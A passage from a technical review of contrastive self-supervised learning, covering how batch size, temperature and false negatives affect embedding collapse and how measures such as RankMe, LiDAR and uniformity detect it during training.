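| 256 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 60.7 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| 1,024 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| 2,048 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| 4,096 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
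| 8,192 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 69.1 |

Under the proportional rule, the gap between the smallest and largest batch shrinks from 7.3 points after 100 passes to 2.4 after 800, as one would expect if small batches only learn more slowly. Under the square-root rule, the gap after 100 passes is only 2.0 points, so most of the original gap came from a learning rate that was too low. But longer training doesn't seem to close the remaining gap, which is 2.6 points after 800 passes.

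None of these models collapsed completely, since that would give 0.1% accuracy. They may still have lost some directions, which could account for the last two or three points, but we can't tell without spectra for the runs. Chen and colleagues also tried batches of up to 32,768, but accuracy levelled off at around 8,192. Longer training continued to help.

### Images that never share a batch

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, studied what mini-batches do to the ideal arrangement of the embeddings. Suppose a dataset has four images, A, B, C and D, and training always puts A with B and C with D. The loss is lowest when A and B point in opposite directions, and C and D do too. Nothing in the loss relates one pair to the other, so several arrangements are equally good:

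| Arrangement | Cosines of the six pairs | Variance | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of four | all −1/3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two batches, pairs at right angles | −1 twice, 0 four times | 0.22 | 2 |
| Two batches, pairs on the same line | −1 four times, 1 twice | 0.89 | 1 |

In the last row, A has the same embedding as C or D, although they are different images, and all the embeddings lie on a line. The average cosine is −1/3 in every row, and only the variance changes.

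For $n$ images in fixed batches of $m$, Lee and colleagues prove that the variance lies in this range:

$$\frac{n-m}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}\ \le\ \mathrm{Var}\ \le\ \frac{n(n-m)}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}$$

Both limits fall as $m$ grows and reach zero when one batch holds the whole dataset. The theorem requires at least $m-1$ embedding dimensions, so with 128 dimensions it covers batches of up to 129 images.

Real training reshuffles the batches, so A and C eventually appear in the same batch. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the ideal simplex is again the best arrangement for InfoNCE if the loss covers every possible batch. Reshuffling therefore counteracts the unevenness, but a finite run may not remove it.

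The gradient on any particular negative pair is also provably larger in a smaller batch, because the loss averages over fewer images and the softmax divides its weight among fewer candidates. Small batches therefore push their images apart more strongly, but give less information about how those images should lie relative to images outside the batch.

The effect is modest in trained networks. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a temperature of 0.2 and randomly drawn batches, the variance of the negative cosines was 0.140 for batches of 512 and 0.165 for batches of 32. Embeddings that cover $r$ directions evenly around zero have a variance of $1/r$, so these values correspond to about seven and six directions, respectively. Clusters of similar images also raise the variance, so this calculation doesn't reliably count all the directions in use. Still, the small change suggests a slight loss of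 spread at the smaller batch size, far from complete collapse.

Lee and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared difference between each negative cosine and $-1/(n-1)$. It improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially with small batches. But with a batch of 512, the penalty lowered the variance by 0.048, about twice the difference in variance between batches of 32 and 512. The penalty must therefore do more than undo the effect of mini-batches, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may also remove variance that reflects real structure in the data.

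### Is repulsion too weak in small batches?

A common explanation is that small batches have few negatives, so repulsion is weak and the model collapses. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) gives a version in which the protection against collapse weakens proportionally as the number of negatives falls.

The gradient doesn't support this. Let $s_+$ be the cosine of the positive pair, $s_k$ the cosine of negative $k$, and $p_+$ and $p_k$ their softmax probabilities. The loss for one view is

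$$L=-\frac{s_+}{\tau}+\log\Big(e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}\Big)$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1-p_+}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=\frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the pushes on all the negatives add up to $(1-p_+)/\tau$, which equals the pull on the positive. Whenever a small batch weakens the total push, it weakens the pull by the same amount.

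Near a constant output, the total, $1-p_+$, hardly depends on batch size. Every candidate has the same probability, so the total is 2/3 for a batch of two images and 0.998 for a batch of 256. The tendency to leave the collapsed state also depends little on batch size. If each image moves by a small random angle, the expected fall in the loss for a batch of two is two thirds of that for a very large batch, and for a batch of 32 it is 98%.

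Batch size matters much more once the model separates images well. Suppose positive pairs have a cosine of 0.8 and the negatives cover a 128-dimensional sphere evenly. The value of $1-p_+$ is then approximately:

| Batch size | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 0.1, a batch of 32 produces very little gradient because the model already matches each view to its partner almost every time. Learning therefore stalls even though the embeddings are still spread out. An optimiser such as LARS, which rescales each layer's gradient, can compensate if the gradient shrinks equally for all views. Rescaling can't correct for differences between views, so a few difficult ones may dominate each update.

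The table also helps explain a result on CIFAR-10. When Chen and colleagues trained for more than 300 passes over the data, a temperature of 0.5 worked best of the three they tried at every batch size, but accuracy at 0.1 improved as the batch grew.

More negatives also make the loss a better estimate of what it would be with unlimited negatives. In *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, Whiteley (2026) proves that for a fixed encoder and $k$ negatives, the expected loss minus $\log k$ is within a constant times $1/k$ of its limit. Larger batches therefore bring diminishing returns, as they do in SimCLR's results.

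Giakoumoglou and colleagues' own experiments don't establish that embeddings collapse at small batch sizes. They trained a small vision transformer on STL-10 with NT-Xent and a second task of predicting hidden patches. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 128 lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 44.2%. With the SIGReg penalty, which favours evenly spread embeddings, accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 52.8%. The penalty clearly helps in small batches, but this comparison measured only accuracy. At a batch size of 512, the effective rank of the 256-dimensional embedding was 168 without the penalty and 88 with it, so the less accurate model's embeddings were spread across more directions.

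In one study of image–text models, a smaller batch put more of the gradient on hard negatives, but this didn't make up for having fewer negatives overall. *Concrete Jungle* (Im, Madhwal and Gupta, 2026) gave each image and caption a hard negative, a counterpart made to be similar but wrong. This negative received more than 32% of the gradient with a batch of 256 and less than 20% with 1,024. Yet the smaller batch lowered general visual performance by a relative 2.16%, and performance on word order and attributes by a relative 1.18%.

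### Medical images in batches of 1 to 64

Three-dimensional scans take so much memory that a batch may hold only one or two. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) compared self-supervised methods with small batches on seven two-dimensional and six three-dimensional medical image datasets.

The IConE method stores a learnable vector, called an anchor, for every training image. The encoder pulls each view of an image towards that image's anchor and towards its other view. A separate penalty pushes apart any two anchors whose cosine similarity is positive. This penalty applies to all the anchors at every step, so it works even when the batch contains one image.

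Almpanakis and Kreshuk report near-complete dimensional collapse of the baseline methods on the three-dimensional data at batch sizes of 1 and 2. They measured collapse with effective rank, RankMe (a nearly identical measure) and LiDAR, which counts the directions that distinguish images despite augmentation. Two-dimensional plots of the outputs also lost their class structure as batches shrank. SimCLR cannot be used with a batch size of 1 because it would have no negatives.

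They also classified each three-dimensional scan by its nearest labelled neighbour. The figures are average balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally:

| Method | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 49.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 50.8 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| VICReg | 50.8 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| BYOL | 54.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| DINO | 55.8 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| IConE | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

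Guessing would score about 40%, because four of the six tasks have only two classes. SimCLR therefore performed rather badly at every batch size, but its output was not constant.

A shortage of negatives can't explain all of this. MoCo v2 takes its negatives from a store of 4,096 earlier embeddings, so it had as many at a batch size of 4 as at 64, yet its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. BYOL uses no negatives, and its accuracy still fell by 3.5 points. Every run used the same base learning rate and 100 passes through the data, so a batch size of 4 meant 16 times as many updates as a batch size of 64, each of them noisier. Batch normalisation is also unreliable with so few scans. A test that retuned the learning rate for each batch size would show how much of the collapse comes from the loss.

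IConE's advantage is also limited to small batches. On the two-dimensional images, SimCLR caught up with it at a batch size of 64, and VICReg was the most accurate method at the larger batch sizes. IConE's standard penalty compares every pair of anchors, which takes about 158 GB of memory for 50,000 images with a batch size of 4. Replacing it with VICReg's variance and covariance penalties reduces this to 1.3 GB.

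### How temperature divides the repulsion

Dividing the push on negative $k$ by the total push gives its share:

$$r_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers only the negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, used this formula to explain what temperature does. Take a photograph of a dog with three negatives:

| Negative | Cosine | Share at 0.1 | Share at 1 |
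|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog | 0.8 | 95.2% | 44.7% |
| A cat | 0.5 | 4.7% | 33.1% |
| A boat | 0.1 | 0.1% | 22.2% |

Suppose the anchor is a photo of a dog, and by far the closest negative is a photo of another dog. At a temperature of 0.1, almost all the repulsion acts on that other dog, while at 1 it is spread fairly evenly across the negatives. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at temperature $\tau$ no negative can have more than $e^{2/\tau}$ times the weight of another. That limit is about 7.4 at a temperature of 1 and about 485 million at 0.1.

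Chen and colleagues measured this concentration in trained SimCLR models, using the entropy of the softmax over 4,096 candidates. Converting the entropy into an equivalent number of equally weighted candidates gives:

| Temperature | Equivalent candidates | Partner identified | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 3 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | about 90 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | about 3,600 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
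| 1 | about 4,000 | 59.1% | 58.0% |

The lowest temperature made the model best at the training task, but the representation was better at 0.1.

At very high temperatures the loss stops favouring the use of many directions. If the cosines are small compared with $\tau$, then apart from a constant

$$\tau L\approx -s_+ +\text{mean}(s_k)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_k)}{2\tau}$$

The average cosine between images depends only on the average embedding. It is lowest when the embeddings average to zero, which can happen even if half point in one direction and half in the opposite direction. Only the variance term rewards using more directions, and its relative weight is ten times greater at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1. Raising the temperature should therefore increase the risk of dimensional collapse.

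Extremely low temperatures carry a different risk. Wang and Liu show that the loss approaches $\max(s_{\max}-s_+,0)/\tau$, where $s_{\max}$ is the cosine of the closest negative. A constant output makes $s_{\max}$ equal to $s_+$, so this limiting loss is zero, its minimum. A model they trained on this limiting loss learned nothing useful. They don't say whether its outputs became constant, but collapse would fit the earlier experience with hardest-negative triplets.

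### Spread against tolerance

Wang and Liu also measured how temperature changes the arrangement of the embeddings. Their uniformity score is minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$ over pairs of embeddings, where $t$ is a fixed positive number. It is 0 for a constant output and rises as the embeddings spread out. Tolerance is the average cosine between images of the same class. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes:

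| Temperature | Linear probe | Uniformity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.53% | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 75.10% | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 69.03% | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.57% | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| High-temperature limit | 48.09% | 1.74 | 0.53 |

As the temperature rises, the embeddings move closer together (lower uniformity) and images of the same class become more similar (higher tolerance). Accuracy peaks at an intermediate temperature, 0.2 or 0.3 on the four datasets tested. High tolerance alone doesn't show that the embeddings are good, since a model that gave every image the same output would have the highest tolerance possible. Uniformity doesn't measure how many dimensions the embeddings use, so the table is consistent with the argument about high temperatures but doesn't prove that dimensions were lost.

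Wang and Liu tested whether emphasis on close negatives is what matters by keeping the equal weights of the high-temperature limit but using only the nearest 4,095 negatives. Accuracy rose from 48.09% to 74.31%, almost matching the best result with the ordinary loss. Choosing close negatives can therefore largely replace a low temperature, at least when the model has a large store of embeddings to choose from.

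### False negatives

The second dog in the example is a false negative, an image that the loss pushes away from the first although a later task would group them together. With random batches and equally common classes, about 0.1% of negatives are false for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whatever the batch size, but larger batches contain more of them. A given image has about a 23% chance of sharing a batch of 256 with another image of its class, and about a 98% chance in a batch of 4,096.

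Large batches therefore nearly always contain some false negatives, and low temperatures concentrate repulsion on them because they tend to be the closest negatives. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains that lowering the temperature spreads the embeddings more but makes training less tolerant of false negatives, so it adapts the temperature during training. *TeMo* (2026), a method for image–text models, instead raises the temperature for more similar pairs, which weakens the repulsion from the closest negatives.

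Datasets with few classes should suffer more from false negatives. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) tested batches of 32 to 512 on recordings from movement sensors. Accuracy peaked at 128 to 256 on most of the four datasets. On HARTH, it fell from 90.33% at 128 to 84.63% at 512, but on SKODA it rose throughout. The paper attributes the decline to a growing proportion of false negatives, but under random sampling only their number grows. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data, which may explain some of the decline.

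Pushing false negatives apart mainly damages the grouping of similar images. It can also spread the embeddings more evenly, so an improving spectrum doesn't rule out this damage.

### Training with fewer negatives in the batch

MoCo stores the embeddings of recent batches in a queue and uses them as negatives, so the number of negatives depends on the queue's length rather than the batch size. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the stored embeddings, which keeps them roughly comparable but adds a second network to memory. Almpanakis and Kreshuk point out that stored embeddings can still be out of date early in training, when the encoder changes quickly. A queue can also be too long for a small dataset. Each of their three-dimensional collections has fewer than 2,000 scans, so a queue of 4,096 also contained older embeddings of the current scan, which MoCo used as negatives.

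Another approach is to keep the gradient from fading when the task becomes easy. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (2021) removes the positive from the denominator:

$$L=-\frac{s_+}{\tau}+\log\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$$

The decoupled loss removes the factor $1-p_+$, so the pull on the positive and the total push on the negatives are both always $1/\tau$. *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans* (2026) adopts the same change for translating between types of medical image, because that factor approaches zero when the positive is very close or the negatives are easy. Combined with NNCLR, another contrastive method, the decoupled loss reached 72.3% on ImageNet with a batch of 512 and 400 passes over the data. It makes better use of a small batch, but it adds no negatives, so the batch is no more varied.

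The sigmoid loss classifies each pair separately as matching or not. For a pair with similarity $s$, scale $t$ and offset $b$, a positive contributes $\log(1+e^{-ts+b})$ and a negative contributes $\log(1+e^{ts-b})$, so the gradient on one pair no longer depends on the others in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) found that it beat the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 32,000. The sigmoid loss worked best at about 32,000 and the softmax loss at about 98,000, while a batch of 307,000 hurt both. A sigmoid loss still needs some negatives, because with a single pair only the positive term remains and a constant output is optimal. Lee and colleagues prove that if the offset $b$ is too low, the best solution pushes negatives so far apart that the positives no longer match perfectly.

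Gradient accumulation, the usual way to imitate a large batch on a small machine, doesn't add negatives. It computes gradients for several small batches and sums them before updating the weights. This gives nearly the same update as one large batch in supervised training, where each image has its own loss, but a contrastive loss depends on which images appear together. A batch of 1,024 compares 523,776 pairs of images, while sixteen batches of 64 compare only 32,256, about 6% as many. Accumulating batches of one image would still give a gradient of zero. To get the full set of negatives, the program must first compute all 1,024 embeddings and the gradient of their joint loss, then run the images through the network again in small groups to update the weights.

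### Very large batches

Large batches leave fewer updates per pass through the data, so practitioners raise the learning rate to compensate, but steps that are too large can cause collapse. For SimCLR with a batch of 32,768, scaling the rate in proportion to batch size gives 38.4, while scaling it with the square root of batch size gives 13.6. Chen and colleagues used square-root scaling for their largest batches. They used the LARS optimizer throughout because ordinary gradient descent with momentum can be unstable when the rate grows in proportion to batch size.

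Splitting a large batch across processors creates two further problems. First, if each processor computes the loss only on its own images, the extra images add no negatives, so the program must gather the embeddings from all processors before computing the loss. Second, information leaks through batch normalisation, which SimCLR prevents by pooling the statistics across processors. MoCo shuffles the images between processors instead, and other methods use layer normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image.

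## Which measurements reveal collapse during training?

Under complete collapse, the standard deviation of the outputs falls to zero and their average cosine similarity rises to 1. Dimensional collapse can leave both at normal values, so detecting it requires the spectrum of the outputs or a summary of it such as RankMe. The loss is mainly useful for catching coding errors. Accuracy on labelled images, if any are available, shows whether the outputs are useful.

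In the formulas below, $M$ is the number of inputs measured, $d$ is the number of coordinates in each output vector, and $u_i$ is the output for input $i$ after scaling to length 1. The outputs are scaled because SimCLR compares only their directions. If all outputs pointed the same way but had different lengths, their unscaled coordinates would vary even though every cosine similarity was 1.

### The loss and its chance level

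When a model's output is constant, its NT-Xent loss is at chance level, $\log(2N-1)$, whereas a healthy model's loss is well below that. A loss near chance doesn't prove collapse, since randomly scattered embeddings also produce it. If the loss is well below chance, the output isn't constant, but this is weak evidence about how many dimensions the embeddings use, because the loss rises only slightly when they use fewer.

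The starting loss is a useful check on the code. An untrained network often gives similar outputs for all images, so its loss starts near chance. Suppose eight processors hold 32 images each. If the program gathers all the embeddings, chance is $\log 511 = 6.24$. If each processor uses only its own images, chance is $\log 63 = 4.14$, so a starting loss near 4.14 suggests that most of the negatives are missing.

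For methods without negatives, such as SimSiam, a very low loss can itself be a sign of collapse.

### Standard deviation and mean cosine

The standard deviation of coordinate $k$ is

$$s_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(u_{ik}-\bar u_k)^2}$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the scaled outputs. It is 0 for a constant output. If the outputs spread evenly over the sphere, it is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.088 for 128 coordinates and 0.022 for 2,048. When Chen and He trained SimSiam with stop-gradient, the average standard deviation stayed near $1/\sqrt d$.

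The mean cosine between different inputs is

$$\bar c=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}u_i^{\top}u_j$$

It is 1 for a constant output and about 0 for an even spread.

These two measurements largely repeat each other. Each $u_i$ has length 1, so the variances of the coordinates add up to

$$\sum_k s_k^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2-\lVert\bar u\rVert^2=1-\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$$

The squared length of the average is itself an average of cosines, including each output's cosine of 1 with itself:

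$$\lVert\bar u\rVert^2=\frac{1}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\bar c$$

With thousands of inputs, $1/M$ is negligible, so the total variance is almost exactly $1-\bar c$. For example, if the mean cosine is 0.36, the total variance is 0.64. If this variance is spread equally over 128 coordinates, each has a standard deviation of 0.071, which is 80% of the healthy value. The second formula also gives the mean cosine without comparing every pair of outputs.

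The average standard deviation also drops when some coordinates vary much more than others, which the mean cosine can miss. If the outputs spread evenly over 32 of 128 coordinates and the rest are zero, the mean cosine is 0, but the average standard deviation is 0.044, half the healthy value. The average detects unused directions this way only when they align with the coordinate axes.

A third useful measurement is the average cosine of positive pairs, which should be well above $\bar c$. In *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured an average squared distance of 0.47 between SimCLR's positives on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.77. The average cosines of positives and of other pairs are both 1 under complete collapse and both near 0 if the outputs are random.

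### Points on a tilted plane

Suppose a model assigns each image an angle $\theta$ and outputs 128 coordinates, with every odd-numbered coordinate equal to $0.125\cos\theta$ and every even-numbered one equal to $0.125\sin\theta$. Each output has length 1, and all of them lie on a circle. If the angles are evenly spread, every coordinate has a standard deviation of $0.125/\sqrt2=0.088$, and the mean cosine similarity between outputs is 0. Outputs spread evenly over the whole sphere would give the same two values, although these outputs vary in only two of 128 directions.

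The same problem arises in any subspace tilted so that all coordinates vary equally. These are the readings for large samples with 128 coordinates:

| Arrangement | Standard deviation | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Uniformity | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two opposite points on a tilted line | 0.088 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Circle in a tilted plane | 0.088 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
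| Even spread over 32 tilted directions | 0.088 | 0 | 0.031 | 3.75 | 32 |
| Even spread over all 128 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.008 | 3.94 | 128 |

Squaring each cosine before averaging stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling. If the outputs average to zero and spread evenly over $r$ directions, the mean squared cosine is $1/r$. A measure called Self-Cluster rescales this number so that an even spread scores 0 and a single point scores 1:

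$$\text{Self-Cluster}=\frac{\overline{c^2}-1/d}{1-1/d}$$

Here $\overline{c^2}$ is the mean squared cosine between different inputs. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) describes Self-Cluster as a matrix norm and shows how to compute it in batches. The printed formula omits the square on the norm, but without it, embeddings that have all collapsed to a single point would not score 1.

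### Uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, introduced the uniformity score that Wang and Liu used to compare temperatures. With the sign chosen so that higher means more spread out, it is

$$U=-\log\left(\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}e^{-t\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $t$ is usually 2. The score is 0 for a constant output, and its maximum approaches $2t$, or 4, as the number of dimensions grows. Wang and Isola prove that only an even distribution over the sphere reaches the maximum in the limit of many points. They point out that the average dot product lacks this property, because any distribution with a mean of zero optimises it. The circle in the tilted plane is an example.

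Uniformity does distinguish the circle from an even spread, but it is insensitive to milder collapse. For an even spread over $r$ directions, their exact formula for $t=2$ gives approximately

$$U\approx 4-\frac{8}{r}$$

Losing three quarters of 128 directions therefore lowers the score only from 3.94 to 3.75. Fang and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data, where setting 80% of the coordinates to zero barely changed the score. Because the score depends only on distances, adding any number of zero coordinates doesn't change it.

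A small difference in code can change the score as much as losing those 96 directions. Some programs include each output's distance to itself, which is always 0. For 256 outputs spread over 128 dimensions, this lowers the expected score from 3.94 to about 3.76. The effect shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

Fang and colleagues propose measuring the distance from the outputs to an even spread instead. They treat both as bell-shaped distributions and use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to produce the other. For outputs of length 1, their formula simplifies to

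$$W=\sqrt{2-\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the singular values of the covariance matrix. $W$ is 0 for an even spread and 1.41 for a constant output. If the outputs average to zero and use a fraction $f$ of the directions evenly, it is $\sqrt{2-2\sqrt f}$. Solving for $f$ turns each of their results into an equivalent share of directions. For MoCo v2 trained on CIFAR-100 with different extra loss terms, this gives:

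| Extra loss term | Uniformity | $W$ | Equivalent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 1.07 | 18% |
| Uniformity | 3.81 | 0.98 | 27% |
| $W$ | 3.86 | 0.28 | 92% |

The last two models differ by only 0.05 in uniformity but by a factor of more than three in the equivalent share. Training on $W$ would improve $W$ regardless, so the singular value spectrum is a better check. Fang and colleagues report that the term based on $W$ eliminated the collapsed singular values, while the uniformity term didn't prevent dimensional collapse effectively.

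### The spectrum

The $d$ singular values of the embedding covariance matrix all equal $1/d$ when the embeddings are unit vectors spread evenly over the sphere, and all equal zero when the output is constant. In real models, the singular values decline when sorted from largest to smallest, and a sudden drop towards zero on a logarithmic plot is the usual sign of dimensional collapse.

Rounding errors keep most singular values slightly above zero, so counting the directions the outputs span requires a threshold. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an effective-rank measure, describes a standard rule for a matrix of outputs with one row per input. For 32-bit numbers, the cut-off is the largest singular value multiplied by the larger dimension of the matrix and by about $10^{-7}$, and any singular value below it is ignored. With 25,600 inputs, the cut-off is 0.26%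 of the largest value. The singular values of the covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of these, so the equivalent cut-off there is about 0.0007%.

The number of inputs also limits the spectrum, because $M$ outputs can vary in at most $M-1$ directions after centring. If we measure a 2,048-dimensional $h$ on a batch of 256 images, at least 1,793 singular values will be zero even if the model has not collapsed.

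Sampling distorts the spectrum even when there are more inputs than dimensions. If 2,048 coordinates are independent with variance 1, the true spectrum is flat, but random matrix theory predicts that a sample of 10,000 gives singular values from about 0.3 to 2.1. With 25,600 inputs, they range from about 0.5 to 1.6. A slope this gentle is therefore not evidence of collapse.

### RankMe

RankMe summarises the spectrum as an effective number of directions. Let $\sigma_k$ be the singular values of the output matrix $Z$, and let $p_k$ be each value's share of their total:

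$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{RankMe}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right)$$

The published version also adds a tiny constant to each $p_k$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each. The sum is $-4\times0.25\times\log 0.25=\log 4$, so RankMe is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the calculation is

$$-0.97\log 0.97-3\times0.01\log 0.01=0.030+0.138=0.168$$

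and $e^{0.168}$ is about 1.2. All four directions still have some variance, but the model effectively uses only one.

Some programs apply the formula to the singular values of the covariance matrix instead. These are squares, which makes the shares more unequal. In the second example, the result drops from 1.18 to 1.003, so readings from the two versions aren't comparable.

Centring also changes the result. Garrido and colleagues define RankMe on the output matrix without a centring step, so an average far from zero adds one large singular value. Suppose 128-dimensional outputs have a mean cosine of 0.99, and their remaining variance is spread evenly over the 127 directions perpendicular to the average. RankMe is about 26 without centring and 127 with it. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the outputs' similarity, so the centred value reflects only the directions in which they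 differ.

If a model gives every input the same embedding, its RankMe is 1 without centring. With centring, every singular value is zero, so each one's share of the total is undefined. Rounding errors may leave small nonzero singular values, however, and if these are spread over many directions, a completely collapsed model can have a high RankMe. The standard deviation or mean cosine should therefore be checked first.

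For outputs with 2,048 dimensions, Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images and found that 10,000 were enough to reach more than 95% of the final RankMe value. They recommend comparing RankMe only between runs of the same method. Measuring it on a dataset other than the training one reduced it by around half, while a count of singular values above a threshold hardly changed. They suggest that some features were rarer in the new images, which made the corresponding singular values smaller but not zero.

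Other summary statistics are sensitive to different parts of the spectrum. Stable rank divides the total variance by the largest variance in any direction. If one direction has variance 10 and 127 others have variance 1, stable rank is 13.7, while RankMe is about 127. In tests on artificial spectra, Arputharaj and colleagues found that stable rank is very sensitive when the spectrum is nearly flat. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is more sensitive when the spectrum is very uneven. Plotting the full spectrum is safer than relying on any one of these numbers.

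Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to describe an output's position, using the distances to its two nearest neighbours. A circle in a tilted plane spans only two directions and a curve can wind through all 128, yet both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, so a low value is not evidence of dimensional collapse.

### LiDAR

A direction can have plenty of variance without carrying information about the images. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, address this by comparing the variation between images with the variation between views of the same image. They take $n$ images, make $q$ views of each and compute two covariance matrices:

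- $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the images' average outputs.
- $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the views around their own image's average, with a small constant $\delta$ added to its diagonal.

They combine these into

$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}}=\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

and apply the entropy formula to the shares of its eigenvalues. LiDAR is high when many directions distinguish images about equally well, and 1 when only one does. For a constant output, the eigenvalues are all zero and the shares are undefined.

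Suppose an output has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 4 between images and 1 between views. The second is noise, with a variance of 0 between images and 5 between views. Both have a total variance of 5, so RankMe is 2. The ratios of between-image to between-view variance are 4 and 0, so LiDAR is 1. Thilak and colleagues prove that adding coordinates of independent noise can't raise LiDAR much when $\delta$ is small, though it can raise the rank of the covariance.

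LiDAR can miss shrinkage that the spectrum shows immediately, so it can't replace the spectrum. If a layer shrinks one direction to 1% of its size, both variances fall by a factor of 10,000 and their ratio stays the same. LiDAR therefore still counts the direction fully until the variance between views becomes comparable with $\delta$.

The number of images should exceed the length of the vector, because the rank of $\Sigma_b$ can't exceed the number of images. For SimCLR, Thilak and colleagues used 5,000 images with ten views each. Running the network takes most of the time. With 10,000 outputs from another method, RankMe took 0.38 seconds and LiDAR 0.53, but producing the outputs took 11 seconds for RankMe and 23 for LiDAR.

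### Accuracy where labels exist

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each held-out image the label of the labelled images whose vectors are most similar to its own. It needs no training, so it is more convenient than a linear probe for frequent checks. If every image has the same vector, the classifier's accuracy is no better than guessing. In a healthy run, accuracy rises during training, as Chen and He observed with SimSiam.

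Low accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse. Chen and He note that a model whose loss diverges can also do no better than guessing. When they fixed the predictor's weights at random values, accuracy was only 1.5%, but they attribute this to a failure to converge rather than collapse because the loss remained high.

Accuracy above guessing doesn't rule out collapse either. Hua and colleagues' completely collapsed model still reached 35% on CIFAR-10. A classifier can use tiny differences between outputs, or differences in an earlier layer.

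### A monitoring routine

1. Choose a fixed set of distinct held-out images, with more images than $h$ or $z$ has coordinates. For SimCLR with a ResNet-50, 10,000 is a reasonable minimum. Use the same cropping every time, and run batch normalisation in evaluation mode so that each output depends only on its own image.
2. Before training starts, record all the measurements for the untrained network. Its outputs may already be similar or have a narrow spectrum, and neither would then be evidence that training caused a collapse.
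3. Every few hundred steps, record the loss, the average standard deviation of $z$, the mean cosine and the average cosine of positive pairs. A small sample is enough for these.
4. After each pass through the data, or every few passes in a long run, plot the centred spectra of $h$ and $z$ and compute RankMe for each. State whether RankMe used centred outputs. Use at least 32-bit arithmetic.
5. At saved checkpoints, compute LiDAR if you need to know whether the variation distinguishes images, and nearest-neighbour accuracy on $h$ if labels exist.

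Measurements of $h$ and $z$ aren't interchangeable and are best kept separate, because the projection head can lose directions that $h$ retains. Garrido and colleagues originally computed RankMe on $z$, but Arputharaj and colleagues used $h$ because public models often come without their projection heads.

The healthy values for $h$ are also different. A ResNet's $h$ has no negative coordinates, so its mean cosine is normally well above 0. For example, if the coordinates were independent and exponentially distributed, it would be about 0.5 with no collapse. The untrained network and earlier checkpoints are better references for $h$ than the ideal values for a sphere.

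Trends are more informative than single readings. Simon and colleagues saw embeddings span only a few directions at first and gain more as training continued, so a narrow spectrum early in training may be temporary. With I-JEPA, a method that predicts hidden parts of an image, Thilak and colleagues saw the rank rise early in training and then fall rapidly.

### From readings to a first change

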